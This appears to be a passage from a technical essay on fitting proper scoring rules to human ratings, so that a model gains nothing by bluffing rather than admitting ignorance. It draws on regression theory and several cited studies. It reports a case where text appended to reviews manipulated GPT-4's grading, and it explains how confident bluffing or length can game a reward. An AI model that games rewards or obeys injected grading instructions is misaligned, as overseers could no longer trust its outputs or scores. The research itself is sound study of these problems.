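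The last row applies a general method from *Properization* (2018), which turns an improper score into a proper one by replacing each report with the one that has the highest expected score under the reviewer's belief. A reviewer who knows nothing does best under the raters' scores by writing "yes", so silence now earns the same as "yes", which is 8 if the proof is correct and 3 if it is flawed. Reviewers no longer gain by bluffing, because they already get the score a bluff would have earned. But the raters gave silence a 4, and the new reward fits their ratings worse than a constant does. The method guarantees a proper reward, but it isn't designed to find the one nearest to the ratings.

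The V-shaped rule's extra 0.62 is easier to justify, because Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) designed the rule in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* to motivate effort, not to match ratings. On the 0–10 scale, reading the proof is worth 2 points under this rule and 1.51 under the nearest proper table. It is worth only 1 under the raters' own scores, because a bluffer already expects 7 out of a possible 8.

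### Leaving some of the profit in place

A designer may accept a reward that leaves a small gain from bluffing. Lu and colleagues call a rule ε-approximately proper if no misreport gains more than ε on average. In the example, the gain from bluffing then has to fall by 3 − ε instead of 3, so the loss in agreement becomes (3 − ε)²/4.72.

| Profit left (ε) | Score for silence | Cost | Correlation with the raters' averages |
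|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.53 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 5.06 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 5.59 | 1.91 | 0.75 |

Removing the first point of profit adds 0.21 to the squared error, the second adds 0.64 and the third adds 1.06. The first small changes to the scores add almost no error because they start at the raters' averages, where squared error is at its minimum and therefore flat. Each later change adds more because it moves a score that is already away from the average. The same pattern holds for other ratings as long as the same inequality is the only one that binds.

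At ε = 0, someone who knows nothing is indifferent between "yes" and silence. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes a weakly proper one strict, so strictness alone loses almost no agreement with raters. A margin large enough to matter loses more. For example, if silence must earn 0.1 more than a bluff, the loss rises from 1.91 to 3.1²/4.72 = 2.04.

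### What raters think of silence

The loss in agreement depends on the square of the profit, so it is sensitive to how raters score an admission of ignorance. If raters gave it 5 instead of 4, with the other scores and frequencies unchanged, the loss would fall from 1.91 to 0.85. At 6 it would be 0.21, and at 7 the ratings would already be proper.

Real ratings can be much further from proper. Suppose raters scored the six combinations as participants did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues (3.75 for a correct answer, 2.98 for a false one and 1.23 for an unexplained refusal), with the frequencies of the worked example. Both guesses then score higher than silence, so two inequalities bind. The nearest proper table is about 1.2 squared points from the average ratings, out of a variance of about 1.45, and its correlation with them is only 0.41. If refusals came with a reason and scored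 1.91, the distance would fall to about 0.6. This is only an illustration, since those participants did not know which answers were false, but it suggests that persuading raters to mark silence less harshly could preserve more fidelity than any refinement of the fit.

Raters may like refusals less when they see more of them. The average satisfaction of 1.91 for explained refusals comes from participants who saw two of them, and among those who saw four it was 1.41. Satisfaction with the correct and false answers stayed about the same. A developer who measures dissatisfaction with refusals on a system that rarely admits ignorance may therefore underestimate it for one that does so often.

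The kind of refusal and the people who receive it matter too. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used cases where a language model refused one request but answered a nearly identical one. Among 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven, and had no distinguishable effect in the other six. Kireyev also cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. These refusals mostly concerned risky requests, so neither result shows how people would score "I don't know", but together they make it unlikely that one figure for the penalty would hold across products.

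### The prior

Bluffing is safer when the answer is more predictable. With the invented raters, someone who knows nothing expects 3 + 5p from "yes" when a share p of the proofs is correct, so the largest gain from bluffing is 5p − 1 for p above one half. Suppose reviewers still give each report as often as before on correct proofs, and as often as before on flawed ones. The loss in agreement is then 0.46 squared points when half the proofs are correct, 1.26 when 70% are and 1.91 when 80% are. When half are correct, both inequalities bind, but either guess gains only 1.5, so the correction is still small.

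The same ratings can therefore be close to proper on one set of questions and far from proper on another. A developer who pools easy and hard questions under one prior also gets the same correction for all of them, which is too weak where the answer is predictable.

### Limits on the score

Li and colleagues need a limit on scores because a designer could otherwise strengthen the incentives by multiplying every score by a large number. When the aim is to match ratings, the ratings already set the scale, so a limit matters only if the nearest proper table contains scores outside it.

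In the example, every corrected score lies between 0 and 10. If the scale started at 1, the score for a wrong "yes" could not fall to 0.46, and the other scores would have to move a little further. The distance from the human ratings would rise only from 1.91 to 1.92. If no score could fall below 3, the raters' own minimum, the distance would rise to 2.29.

Limits matter much more when confident errors are missing from the data. If the reviewers who wrongly wrote "yes" had written "no" instead, nobody in the data would call a flawed proof correct. The raters would never have scored a wrong "yes", so the score the reward gives it would not affect the squared error. A score of −12 would remove the whole advantage of writing "yes" over staying silent, because 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 4, which is the score for silence. Every other score could stay where the raters put it, so the change adds no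 measured error.

This apparent success has two weaknesses. Any score below −12 fits equally well, so the data do not determine the penalty. And if the system later produces wrong "yes" reports, which raters would score at 3, each one adds a squared error of 15² = 225. If one report in a hundred is wrong in this way, these errors add 2.25 to the average squared error.

With a floor of 0, even the harshest possible penalty leaves a bluffer with an expected score of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is 2.4 more than silence earns. Removing that advantage requires changing scores that the raters did supply. A right "yes" falls to 6.91, silence rises to 5.53, and the loss in agreement with the raters is 2.4²/3.92 = 1.47. The floor has to be part of the fit, because a developer who first fits the table without it and then replaces −12 with 0 brings back the full advantage of 2.4.

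### The mix of reports

Frequencies affect the loss of agreement even when every combination occurs. Suppose only 4% of reviews are silent instead of 40%, with the other reports in the same proportions as before. The raters' scores still give 3 points for bluffing. But changing the score for silence now reduces agreement very little, so that score rises to 6.84 while the others barely change, and the loss falls to 0.34. Responses from existing models may be similarly skewed, since Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF use more expressions of certainty than of doubt.

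The loss of agreement can be small on such data and larger later. Once a system trains on a reward that no longer rewards bluffing, it should admit ignorance more often, which changes the mix. If the share of silent reviews returned to 40%, the table fitted to the 4% data would be 3.24 squared points from the raters' averages. The best proper table for that mix is 1.91 away, so refitting would recover 1.33 points, and the remaining 1.91 would come from requiring the table to be proper.

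If the raters' averages were proper, none of this would happen, because the nearest proper table would be m itself for any mix of reports. Buja and colleagues show that the best-fitting straight line likewise depends on where the observations fall only if the true relationship is curved. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) turns this dependence into a general definition of misspecification. For rewards, the definition suggests testing whether the averages are proper by fitting the best proper table twice, on samples that come from the same raters and questions but contain different shares of silence. If the two tables differ by more than chance would explain, the averages are not proper.

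### Several facts at once

Suppose a review covers ten independent facts, each with the ratings and frequencies of the worked example, and both the raters and the reward average over the facts. The corrections for different facts partly cancel, so the squared error of the whole score is 1.91/10 = 0.19. The variance of the raters' averages also falls to a tenth, so the correlation is still 0.75. Someone who bluffs on all ten facts still gains 3 points under the raters' scores. The squared error can therefore be much smaller on long reviews than on short ones even when the loss of agreement is the same. If the corrections always moved together, because reviewers knew either everything or nothing, they would not cancel and the squared error would stay at 1.91.

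Raters may also care about combinations of points. An instructor might give 8 to any review that gets at least one of two points right, and 4 to one that mentions neither. Suppose each point holds half the time and reviewers know each one half the time, all independently, and say nothing about a point they don't know. An additive reward, which sums a separate score for each point, cannot match these ratings. The closest one gives 5 to a reviewer who knows neither point, 7 to one who knows a single point and 9 to one who knows both. It is off by 1 on every review, so its squared error is 1.

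All of that loss comes from adding up scores across points, and none comes from properness. The instructor's marks fit a proper rule in which the reviewer names one point to be graded on and gets 8 if right and 0 if wrong, or 4 for naming none. A guess gets 4 on average, the same as silence. The additive reward is also proper, giving 4.5 for a right verdict on each point, 2.5 for silence and 0.5 for a wrong verdict.

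A proper rule can score only the best-known fact instead of summing scores across all the facts, and Li and colleagues find that this can motivate effort far better than summing. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, study a threshold rule that gives full marks if the reports pass a standard and nothing otherwise. Many instructors grade roughly like this, so an additive reward might fit their grades badly even if their grading gave nobody a reason to bluff.

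The two losses can be separated exactly. Let a be the additive reward closest to the raters' averages m, with no condition about incentives. For every additive reward s,

average of (m − s)² = average of (m − a)² + average of (a − s)².

The first part is the loss from additivity. When s is the best proper reward, the second part is the additional loss from properness. The equation holds because sums and differences of additive rewards are also additive, so the error m − a has no additive component that could interact with a − s. Lu and colleagues fit only additive rules, so the distance between their rule and the instructor's average marks includes both parts.

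The second part depends on having imposed additivity first. Even when the raters' own scores are proper, the closest additive reward can be improper. This can happen if reviewers tend to be silent about one fact when another fact makes the raters generous. Requiring properness then adds a loss among additive rewards that it would not add among all rewards, and a designer could avoid that loss by letting the reward depend on combinations of facts.

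## Can the constraint improve the fit when ratings are few?

With few ratings, a developer knows the raters' averages only approximately, and a free fit copies the sampling noise along with the averages. Requiring that honest reports receive the highest expected reward rules out some of the patterns that noise produces. A proper reward can therefore predict new ratings better than a free one, even if the free one would predict better with unlimited ratings. Statisticians study this trade-off as regression under *shape constraints*, which are requirements on the form of a fitted function, such as that it be increasing or convex.

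### A slope that has to rise

Suppose reviewers state a probability r that a proof is correct. A proper rule gives them a score of G(r) + G'(r)(θ − r), where G is convex and θ is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is flawed. For a given r, the score is therefore G'(r) higher when the proof is correct, and this difference never falls as r rises because G is convex. Conversely, any rising sequence of differences comes from some proper rule, because we can treat the differences as slopes, add them up to get a convex G, and use the formula to get the scores.

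Now suppose the raters' average scores produce these differences for reports of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%:

−4, 1, 2, −3, 4.

The fall from 2 to −3 breaks the rule. *Isotonic regression* finds the sequence that never falls and has the smallest squared error. It works from left to right and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order:

1. The numbers −4, 1 and 2 are in order, so they stay as they are.
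2. The next number, −3, is below 2. Averaging the two gives −0.5 for both.
3. The earlier 1 is now too high, so it joins them. The average of 1, 2 and −3 is 0.
4. The −4 is below 0 and the final 4 is above it, so the work is finished.

The fitted differences are −4, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The squared changes are 1, 4 and 9, which average 2.8 across the five reports. Averaging is correct because two neighbours in the wrong order must share a value in the best fit. If their fitted values differed, moving one towards the other would reduce the error. The algorithm gives more weight to averages based on more ratings.

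*Convex regression* fits G itself. If reports are calibrated, so that 70% of the proofs rated "70% likely" are correct, the average score of the 70% reports estimates G(0.7). For evenly spaced reports, convexity means that no value lies above the average of its two neighbours. Suppose the average scores at 10%, 50% and 90% are 5, 7 and 6. The middle score is 1.5 above the average of its neighbours, and the nearest convex values are 5.5, 6 and 6.5, which lie on a straight line. For larger problems, including those with several inputs, *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimation of a Multivariate Convex Regression Function* (Seijo and Sen, 2010) computes the fit as a quadratic program, which minimises squared error subject to linear inequalities.

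*Convex Regression at Scale* (2026) explains that isotonic fits typically consist of flat steps, while convex fits typically consist of straight pieces that meet at corners. The tables for "yes", "no" and silence have a convex curve made of three straight pieces.

### What the constraint adds and what it removes

The constraint adds error equal to the squared distance from the raters' true averages to the nearest permitted reward, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it. The constrained and free fits both have sampling error as well. If the free fit estimates n averages separately, and each measured average has noise variance s², its expected squared error is s² per average.

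The constraint cannot make the sampling part larger. An inequality in the work of Fang and Guntuboyina implies that the constrained fit's expected error is at most the squared distance plus s². Usually it is less. If the true differences at five reports are all equal, noise still makes the measured ones go up and down, and isotonic regression averages away the falls. For normally distributed noise the expected error is then exactly

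(s²/5) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 0.46 s².

With 100 reports, the same formula gives 0.05 s². If the true differences rise steeply, noise rarely puts them in the wrong order, so the constraint removes little.

The constraint removes even more noise when the truth violates it badly. Fang and Guntuboyina work out examples with six averages and very little noise. When the truth is flat, the isotonic fit's squared errors from noise add up to 2.45 s², compared with 6 s² for a free fit. When the truth falls steadily (5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5), they add up to only s², because the fit replaces all six numbers with a single average. But that fit also misses the truth by 11.7 squared points per average, which is more than removing a small amount of noise can make up for.

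### How quickly the sampling error shrinks

The main results are for n ratings, each at a different input. The table shows how the error falls when the truth satisfies the constraint, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Constraint | True curve | Error shrinks like | Ten times the ratings divide it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | Rises steadily | n^(−2/3) | 4.6 |
| Convex | General, evenly spaced inputs | n^(−4/5) | 6.3 |
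| Convex | General, worst spacing | n^(−2/3) | 4.6 |
| Either | k flat or straight pieces | k/n | 10 |

Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen (2013), in *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems*, proved that the mean squared error of isotonic regression shrinks at rates ranging from n^(−2/3) when the true function rises steadily to (log n)/n when it is constant. They assume only that the noise is independent, averages zero and has the same variance everywhere. For normal noise, they also showed that in two broad cases no other method can do much better across all functions near the true one.

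The faster rate for few pieces doesn't require knowing where the pieces begin. Bellec (2015), in *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression*, compares isotonic regression with a fit that is given the location of every piece. Not having these locations multiplies the sampling error by at most log(en/k), where n is the number of inputs, k is the number of pieces, and e is about 2.72. For 100 inputs and three pieces, that is a factor of 4.5.

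Bellec also explains that any rising sequence of values can be made to lie on a convex curve by placing the inputs so that the gaps between them shrink geometrically. With that spacing, requiring convexity adds no restriction beyond requiring the curve to rise. Reports such as 90%, 99% and 99.9% are spaced this way, so a developer who collects many reports near certainty may gain less from convexity than the n^(−4/5) rate suggests.

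In one dimension, ordinary smoothing also reaches n^(−4/5) if the curve's second derivative is bounded, so these rates do not show that a constraint beats every unconstrained method. But smoothing requires choosing how much to smooth, whereas a convex least-squares fit needs no tuning.

A reward that accepts probabilities for d facts at once has a convex curve in d dimensions, which least squares can estimate poorly. Kur, Gao and colleagues (2020) proved in *Convex Regression in Multidimensions* that with n ratings, the error of least squares shrinks like n^(−4/(d+4)) for up to four dimensions, close to the best possible rate. From five dimensions on, it shrinks like n^(−2/d), although other methods can still reach n^(−4/(d+4)) for convex functions of bounded height and slope. With ten facts, halving the error takes 32 times as many ratings under least squares and about 11 times as many under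 the best method. The result assumes normal noise and a domain with flat faces. The domain here has flat faces because lists of ten probabilities fill a ten-dimensional cube.

Having few pieces also helps less when there are many dimensions. With n ratings in d dimensions, the least-squares error rate for a curve with k pieces is k/n when d is at most 4 and (k/n)^(4/d) when d is larger. A large measured loss for a convex reward with many inputs may therefore come from least squares and too few ratings rather than from convexity. An additive reward avoids the problem by fitting a separate one-dimensional curve for each fact, but it cannot match raters who care about combinations of facts.

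### A crossover at about 20 ratings

Raters' averages are seldom exactly proper, so a useful bound has to allow for a truth outside the family. An *oracle inequality* does this by bounding the fit's error by the squared distance to a permitted curve plus a term for sampling noise. Chatterjee and colleagues' version multiplied this sum by 6 and assumed that the truth satisfied the constraint. Bellec removed both the factor and the assumption, for normal noise. For isotonic regression and any true values, the expected error per input is at most

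(squared distance to a rising sequence with k steps) + s² × (k/n) × log(en/k).

With a factor of 1, the bound is tight enough to determine fairly exactly when a constrained fit starts to outperform a free one, whereas a factor of 6 would make it too loose.

Suppose reviewers choose among 100 reports, from 0% to 99%. At each report, raters score m reviews of correct proofs and m reviews of flawed ones. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the measured difference between the two averages has a noise variance of 2 × 2.25/m = 4.5/m. This is also the mean squared error of a free fit, which estimates each difference separately. Suppose also that the true differences are slightly improper, and that the nearest rising sequence has three steps and differs from them by 0.2 squared points on average.

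The constrained fit's error is at least 0.2, because no rising sequence is closer to the truth than that. It is at most 0.2 + 0.135 × 4.5/m, by Bellec's inequality.

| Ratings per average (m) | Error of the free fit | Error of the constrained fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.225 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.20 to 0.21 |

The constrained fit is certain to have a lower expected error than the free fit with 19 ratings or fewer, and a higher one with 23 or more. The same ordering holds for predictions of new ratings. If the true differences were only 0.02 from a rising sequence, the free fit would start to have the lower expected error at about 200 ratings. A free fit that smoothed across neighbouring reports would do so with fewer ratings than one that didn't.

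The six-number tables for "yes", "no" and silence have much less noise to remove. If N ratings divide among the six combinations in proportion to their frequencies, the free table has an expected error of 6 × 2.25/N = 13.5/N. The correction for the invented raters enforces one inequality, which removes about one sixth of that error but adds 1.91. The free and corrected tables would have the same expected error at N = 1.2, which is fewer ratings than the six numbers to estimate. So in this example the constraint doesn't improve the fit at any realistic sample size.

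The answer would change if raters gave silence 6.5 instead of 4. The bluffing profit would then be 0.5, and the loss with unlimited ratings only 0.05. If we assume normally distributed noise and consider only this inequality, the constrained table would predict better with fewer than about 30 ratings. Covering more facts wouldn't raise this threshold per fact, because each fact adds six numbers to estimate.

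### Credit, exposure histories and batteries

Fields outside reward design have more direct measurements, because lenders and engineers often require predictions to move in a known direction. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), Koklev trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to predict which borrowers will default. Koklev trained them with and without directional constraints, such as a rule that a higher ratio of debt to income could never lower the predicted risk. Both versions had the same data, inputs and choice of settings, and Koklev repeated the comparison with three software libraries.

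AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The table gives relative changes averaged over the libraries. Its last column comes from a separate test with one library, XGBoost, in which Koklev reversed every constraint.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score | Loss in AUC, constraints reversed |
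|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

Across individual libraries, the change in AUC ranged from a gain of 0.5% to a loss of 2.9%, and on the two largest datasets the loss never exceeded about 0.2%. In the Polish results, the constrained models ranked companies almost as well as the unconstrained ones, but their probabilities were clearly worse, so the AUC alone would not have shown most of the damage.

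In theory, the measured loss of fit from a false constraint should tend to rise with the sample size, because more data reduces the noise but not the error the constraint introduces. The tiny losses on the large datasets therefore suggest that the constraints there were nearly true, or that other inputs supplied the same information. Koklev suggests that the Polish losses come from having many constraints relative to the sample size, but the five datasets differ in too many ways to tell whether this is right. Training on random subsets of one dataset would be a better test.

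The results also do not establish a benefit for small samples. On German Credit, one library's AUC improved by 0.5% under the constraints, but with only 300 test cases, the 95% interval runs from a 0.8% loss to a 1.9% gain.

In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) studied risk scores computed from a history of exposures, such as how much of a credit limit someone used each month. The score could not fall when any past exposure rose. Tan reports little or no loss of accuracy compared with unconstrained sequence models in the main tests. The data were synthetic and the true risk was designed to obey the constraint, so the distance to the family was zero. The result confirms that a well-built monotone model can be accurate when the constraint is true, but it is not evidence about accuracy when the constraint is false.

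Tan also argues that when regulations or policy already require monotonicity, a monotone model should be compared with another monotone model rather than with an unconstrained one. In one such comparison, models using a fixed set of hand-made summaries lost up to 0.019 in AUC when the set did not cover the actual rate at which old exposures faded. The choice of monotone model thus mattered more than the constraint itself, and the same can be true of the choice among proper rewards.

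Simhaa and Kattumannil (2026), in *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection*, ran simulations in which they knew the true curve relating a battery's health to its risk of failure. They fitted flexible curves called splines, with and without the requirement that risk never rises as health improves. Both fits included a penalty that shrinks the coefficients and so limits how closely the curve can follow noise. The table gives the squared error of the fitted curves.

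| Simulation | Free spline | Monotone spline |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone truth, ordinary penalty | 0.444 | 0.527 |
| Mildly non-monotone truth | 0.589 | 0.687 |
| 100 batteries, almost no penalty | 0.713 | 0.161 |
| 100 batteries, light penalty | 0.130 | 0.196 |
| 500 batteries, almost no penalty | 0.151 | 0.071 |

With 100 batteries and almost nothing else to control the noise, the constraint cut the error by more than three quarters. With 500 batteries it cut the error by about half. But a light penalty did slightly better than the constraint at 100 batteries, and adding the constraint to the penalty increased the error. A developer who finds that a constraint improves the fit on few ratings should therefore check whether ordinary regularisation would have done the same.

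The loss under a monotone truth is odd, because a true constraint should not worsen the fit. The free curves in those simulations were always monotone. If both methods had minimised the same penalised error, the free curve would have been the best monotone curve, and the two errors would have been equal. The gap of 0.083 must therefore come from how the monotone spline represents or penalises curves, not from monotonicity. Under the mildly non-monotone truth the gap was 0.098, so the false constraint may account for only a small part of that gap.

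On real batteries, the two splines performed almost equally well. Over nine prediction tasks, the average Brier score was 0.0858 for the free spline and 0.0862 for the monotone one, although eight of the nine free curves rose in places with better health.

### Why a constraint can cost no more than its inputs are worth

A small measured loss can also mean that the constrained inputs contributed little to the model's fit. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) expresses this as a bound. Let F be the set of all functions of the available inputs, C the set of those that satisfy a shape constraint on some of the inputs, and B the set of those that ignore these inputs.

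1. A function that ignores an input is constant in it. A constant never falls and never rises, and it is also convex. So every function in B satisfies the constraint, and B lies inside C, which lies inside F.
2. The smallest error in a larger set cannot exceed the smallest error in a smaller one. Hence the best error in F is at most the best in C, which is at most the best in B.
3. Subtracting the best error in F gives

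0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ value of the constrained inputs,

where the value of the inputs is the extra error of the best function that has to do without them.

The proof works for any measure of error and does not require the constraint to be true. No tighter general bound is possible. For example, suppose a single input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the right answer is always the other value, and the constraint prevents the prediction from falling as the input rises. The best permitted function and the best function that ignores the input are then both wrong half the time.

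Kriuk tested the bound by sorting 26,681 wildfire records into three ordered classes. The constraints required predicted severity to only rise or only fall as each of four weather inputs increased, with the directions estimated from the training data. Latitude and longitude were unconstrained, and Kriuk then repeated the comparison without them. The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that weights the classes equally.

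| Other inputs | Free model | Constrained model | Without weather | Cost of the constraint | Value of the weather inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.703 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| None | 0.736 | 0.389 | 0.313 | 0.347 | 0.423 |

The same kind of constraint on the same weather inputs reduced the model's fit seven times as much when the model had no coordinates, removing 82% of the benefit of those inputs. When the model had coordinates, a fire's location gave it much of the information it needed, so constraining the weather inputs did limited harm.

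How often a free model violates a constraint is also a poor predictor of how much enforcing it will reduce agreement with raters. With coordinates available, the free model moved in the wrong direction, according to the textbook, in 48% of the checks, about the rate expected by chance. Enforcing the textbook directions still reduced agreement by only 0.050, because many of those violations had little effect on the predictions.

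The results also depend on how the data are split. When Kriuk tested the models on unseen regions in blocks of 2 degrees, the gain in score from the weather inputs fell to 0.043 and the loss from the constraint fell to 0.018. With blocks of 10 degrees, the weather inputs added only 0.005, and the constraint appeared to improve the score by 0.014. In principle, some models must score at least as well as others because they can represent everything the others can, so Kriuk estimated the noise from cases where they scored worse. The largest such reversal in 318 comparisons was 0.022, so smaller measured effects of the constraint, including these two, are unreliable in this experiment.

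A claim that a constraint barely reduces agreement with raters should therefore also report how much agreement falls when the constrained inputs are removed. A loss of 0.01 from the constraint is impressive if removing those inputs lowers agreement by 0.30, but it means almost nothing if removing them lowers agreement by only 0.01.

Koklev did not report how much the constrained inputs contribute to AUC on the credit data, but the reversed constraints give a minimum. The bound applies to false constraints as well as true ones, so the inputs must contribute at least as much as the reversed constraints lose, apart from sampling and fitting error. On Give Me Some Credit, that minimum is about 21% of the AUC, and the correct constraints lost only 0.2%, a small fraction of what the inputs contribute. On Polish Bankruptcy, the minimum is only about 4%, and the correct constraints lost more than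 half that amount.

### The bound applied to rewards

The argument also applies to proper rewards because a score that ignores the report is proper, even if it depends on the question or on whether the proof was correct. Requiring properness therefore adds no more error than using the best reward that ignores the report.

A reward that depends only on whether the proof is correct comes closest to the invented raters' averages when it gives 6.21 to every review of a correct proof and 5.15 to every review of a flawed one. Its squared distance from those averages is then 4.22, slightly below the 4.40 for a constant score. Requiring the reward to be proper adds 1.91 to the squared distance, which removes 45% of what the report contributes to agreement with the raters.

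Before building any proper reward, a developer can estimate this limit by fitting a free reward twice, once with the report and once without it. If the two fits predict new ratings almost equally well, the developer is bound to find later that making the reward proper loses little agreement with raters. This could easily happen when ratings depend mainly on the question, for example because raters give every answer to an easy question a high score.

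Unlike a fire, which cannot change the coordinates used in a wildfire model, the author of a response can change its length and tone. Suppose a reward is proper in how it scores verdicts but also takes length as an unconstrained input. Reviews that say "I don't know" tend to be short and raters mark them down, so the fitted reward gives short reviews low scores. The constraint then hardly reduces agreement with the raters, but a reviewer who knows nothing can again gain by writing a long, confident verdict. Extra inputs recover agreement without weakening properness only if the author of the response cannot influence them.

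## How closely have proper rewards been fitted to human scores?

The most direct evidence comes from the homework reviews described earlier. Wu and Hartline chose several proper rules in advance and compared their scores with an instructor's. Lu and colleagues later fitted the score tables to the instructor's marks, using two of the same three classes. Neither study fitted an unconstrained reward to the same facts, so neither measures how much agreement is lost by requiring the reward to be proper. They do show how strongly agreement with a human rater depends on which proper rule a designer picks.

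### Three classes and four rules chosen in advance

Wu and Hartline used students' reviews of homework from two undergraduate algorithms classes and a graduate class in mechanism design, a branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people. The first algorithms class supplied 276 reviews by 23 students across 12 assignments, the second 240 reviews by 24 students across 10, and the graduate class 112 reviews by 12 students across 8. The instructor had reviewed the same homework and graded each student's written review.

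All four rules use V-shaped scores for single facts but combine those scores differently. The plain average counts every fact. The filtered average groups the facts by topic and scores only the two topics with the most facts, on the reasoning that a topic with many distinct points takes more work to assess. The other two rules score only the best-known fact within each topic. For comparison, GPT-4 read each student's review alongside the instructor's and gave a score directly.

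The study then ranked the students by their average scores over the term. The table gives Spearman correlations between these rankings and two others, one by the instructor's marks for written reviews and one by overall course grades.

| Score | Compared with | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Instructor's marks | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Filtered average | Instructor's marks | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
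| Direct GPT-4 score | Instructor's marks | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Plain average | Course grades | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Filtered average | Course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Direct GPT-4 score | Course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's marks | Course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Direct scoring agreed better with the instructor in the two undergraduate classes and worse in the graduate one. Wu and Hartline suggest that GPT-4 benefited from the instructor's marking rubric in its prompt but may have known too little about mechanism design. The classes are small, though, so the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.85 for a rank correlation of 0.65 among 23 students, and about 0.1 to 0.9 for one of 0.63 among 12. The filtered average was also the steadiest of the four rules the study compared on these same classes, so it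 might do a little worse on a fourth class.

More surprisingly, in all three classes the filtered average matched the students' ranking by course grade more closely than the instructor's own marks did, even though those grades include marks for peer reviewing. In most cases where the rule and the instructor disagreed strongly about a student, one or more outlying marks had moved the instructor's average. Some of the agreement a proper rule loses may therefore be agreement with the rater's mistakes. However, course grades also depend on homework and exams, so they measure how good a student is overall, which isn't quite the same as how well the student reviews.

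The choice of language model to read the reviews affected agreement with the instructor more than the choice of rule did. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the filtered average's correlation from 0.65 to 0.18 in the first algorithms class and from 0.65 to 0.11 in the second, although the rule was equally proper with both models. GPT-3.5 summarised the instructor's reviews badly, often splitting one topic into several, and the filter then kept the wrong topics. If only the GPT-3.5 version had been compared with direct scoring by GPT-4, the loss might have been wrongly attributed to properness.

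Wu and Hartline also tried to manipulate the direct scores by appending text to the reviews that told the model to mark somewhat more generously. The average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt had warned the model about such attempts and told it to give them zero. They did not run the same attack on the proper rules, whose resistance rests on the two theorems.

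### Why averages over a term look better than single reviews

Averaging over 10 or 12 reviews removes much of the noise in both sets of scores, which can raise the correlation between them substantially. Suppose a student's general ability accounts for 20% of the variance in both the rule's scores and the instructor's marks, and the rest of the variance is unrelated. The correlation for single reviews is then 0.20. Averaging over 12 reviews shrinks the unrelated part from 0.8 to 0.067, so the correlation between the averages is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.067) = 0.75.

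Lu and colleagues measured agreement on single reviews and found that the plain average of V-shaped scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.30 with the instructor's marks. This lower figure is the relevant one for training, where a reward scores one response at a time. Averaging may not explain the whole difference between the figures, because they also used different language models and a different way of summarising the reviews.

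### The convex programme

For each assignment, the language model produces a list of m facts, usually 10 to 12. Let rᵢ be what a review says about fact i, θᵢ what the instructor found, and s the instructor's mark for the review, divided by 10. Each fact gets its own table Sᵢ of six numbers. Lu and colleagues choose all the tables together to minimise the average over reviews of

(S₁(r₁, θ₁) + S₂(r₂, θ₂) + … + Sₘ(rₘ, θₘ) − s)²,

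subject to two conditions:

- Every table satisfies the six properness inequalities, with that fact's own prior.
- The total lies between 0 and 1 for every possible combination of reports and truths.

With 12 facts there are about 2.2 billion such combinations. But the scores from the tables are added together, so it is enough that the highest scores from each table sum to at most 1 and the lowest sum to at least 0. The problem is convex and was solved by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

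The programme doesn't need separate weights for important and unimportant facts. If a fact doesn't matter to the instructor, its table can give nearly the same score whatever the review says. On an assignment about comparing the growth of functions, the fitted tables for clarity and structure were almost flat, while "Part B is correct" had a large effect on the score.

### Results on 516 reviews

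The data come from the two algorithms classes and cover 516 reviews of 148 submissions across 22 assignments. The first four columns below are from the paper, with errors in squared points on the instructor's 0-to-10 scale. The last column is calculated from them.

| Rule | Squared error | Pearson | Spearman | Error after the best shift and stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper tables | 1.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.73 |
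| Best constant | 3.74 | – | – | 3.74 |
| Average of V-shaped scores | 9.54 | 0.29 | 0.30 | about 3.4 |
| V-shaped score on the best-known fact | 18.36 | 0.21 | 0.21 | about 3.6 |

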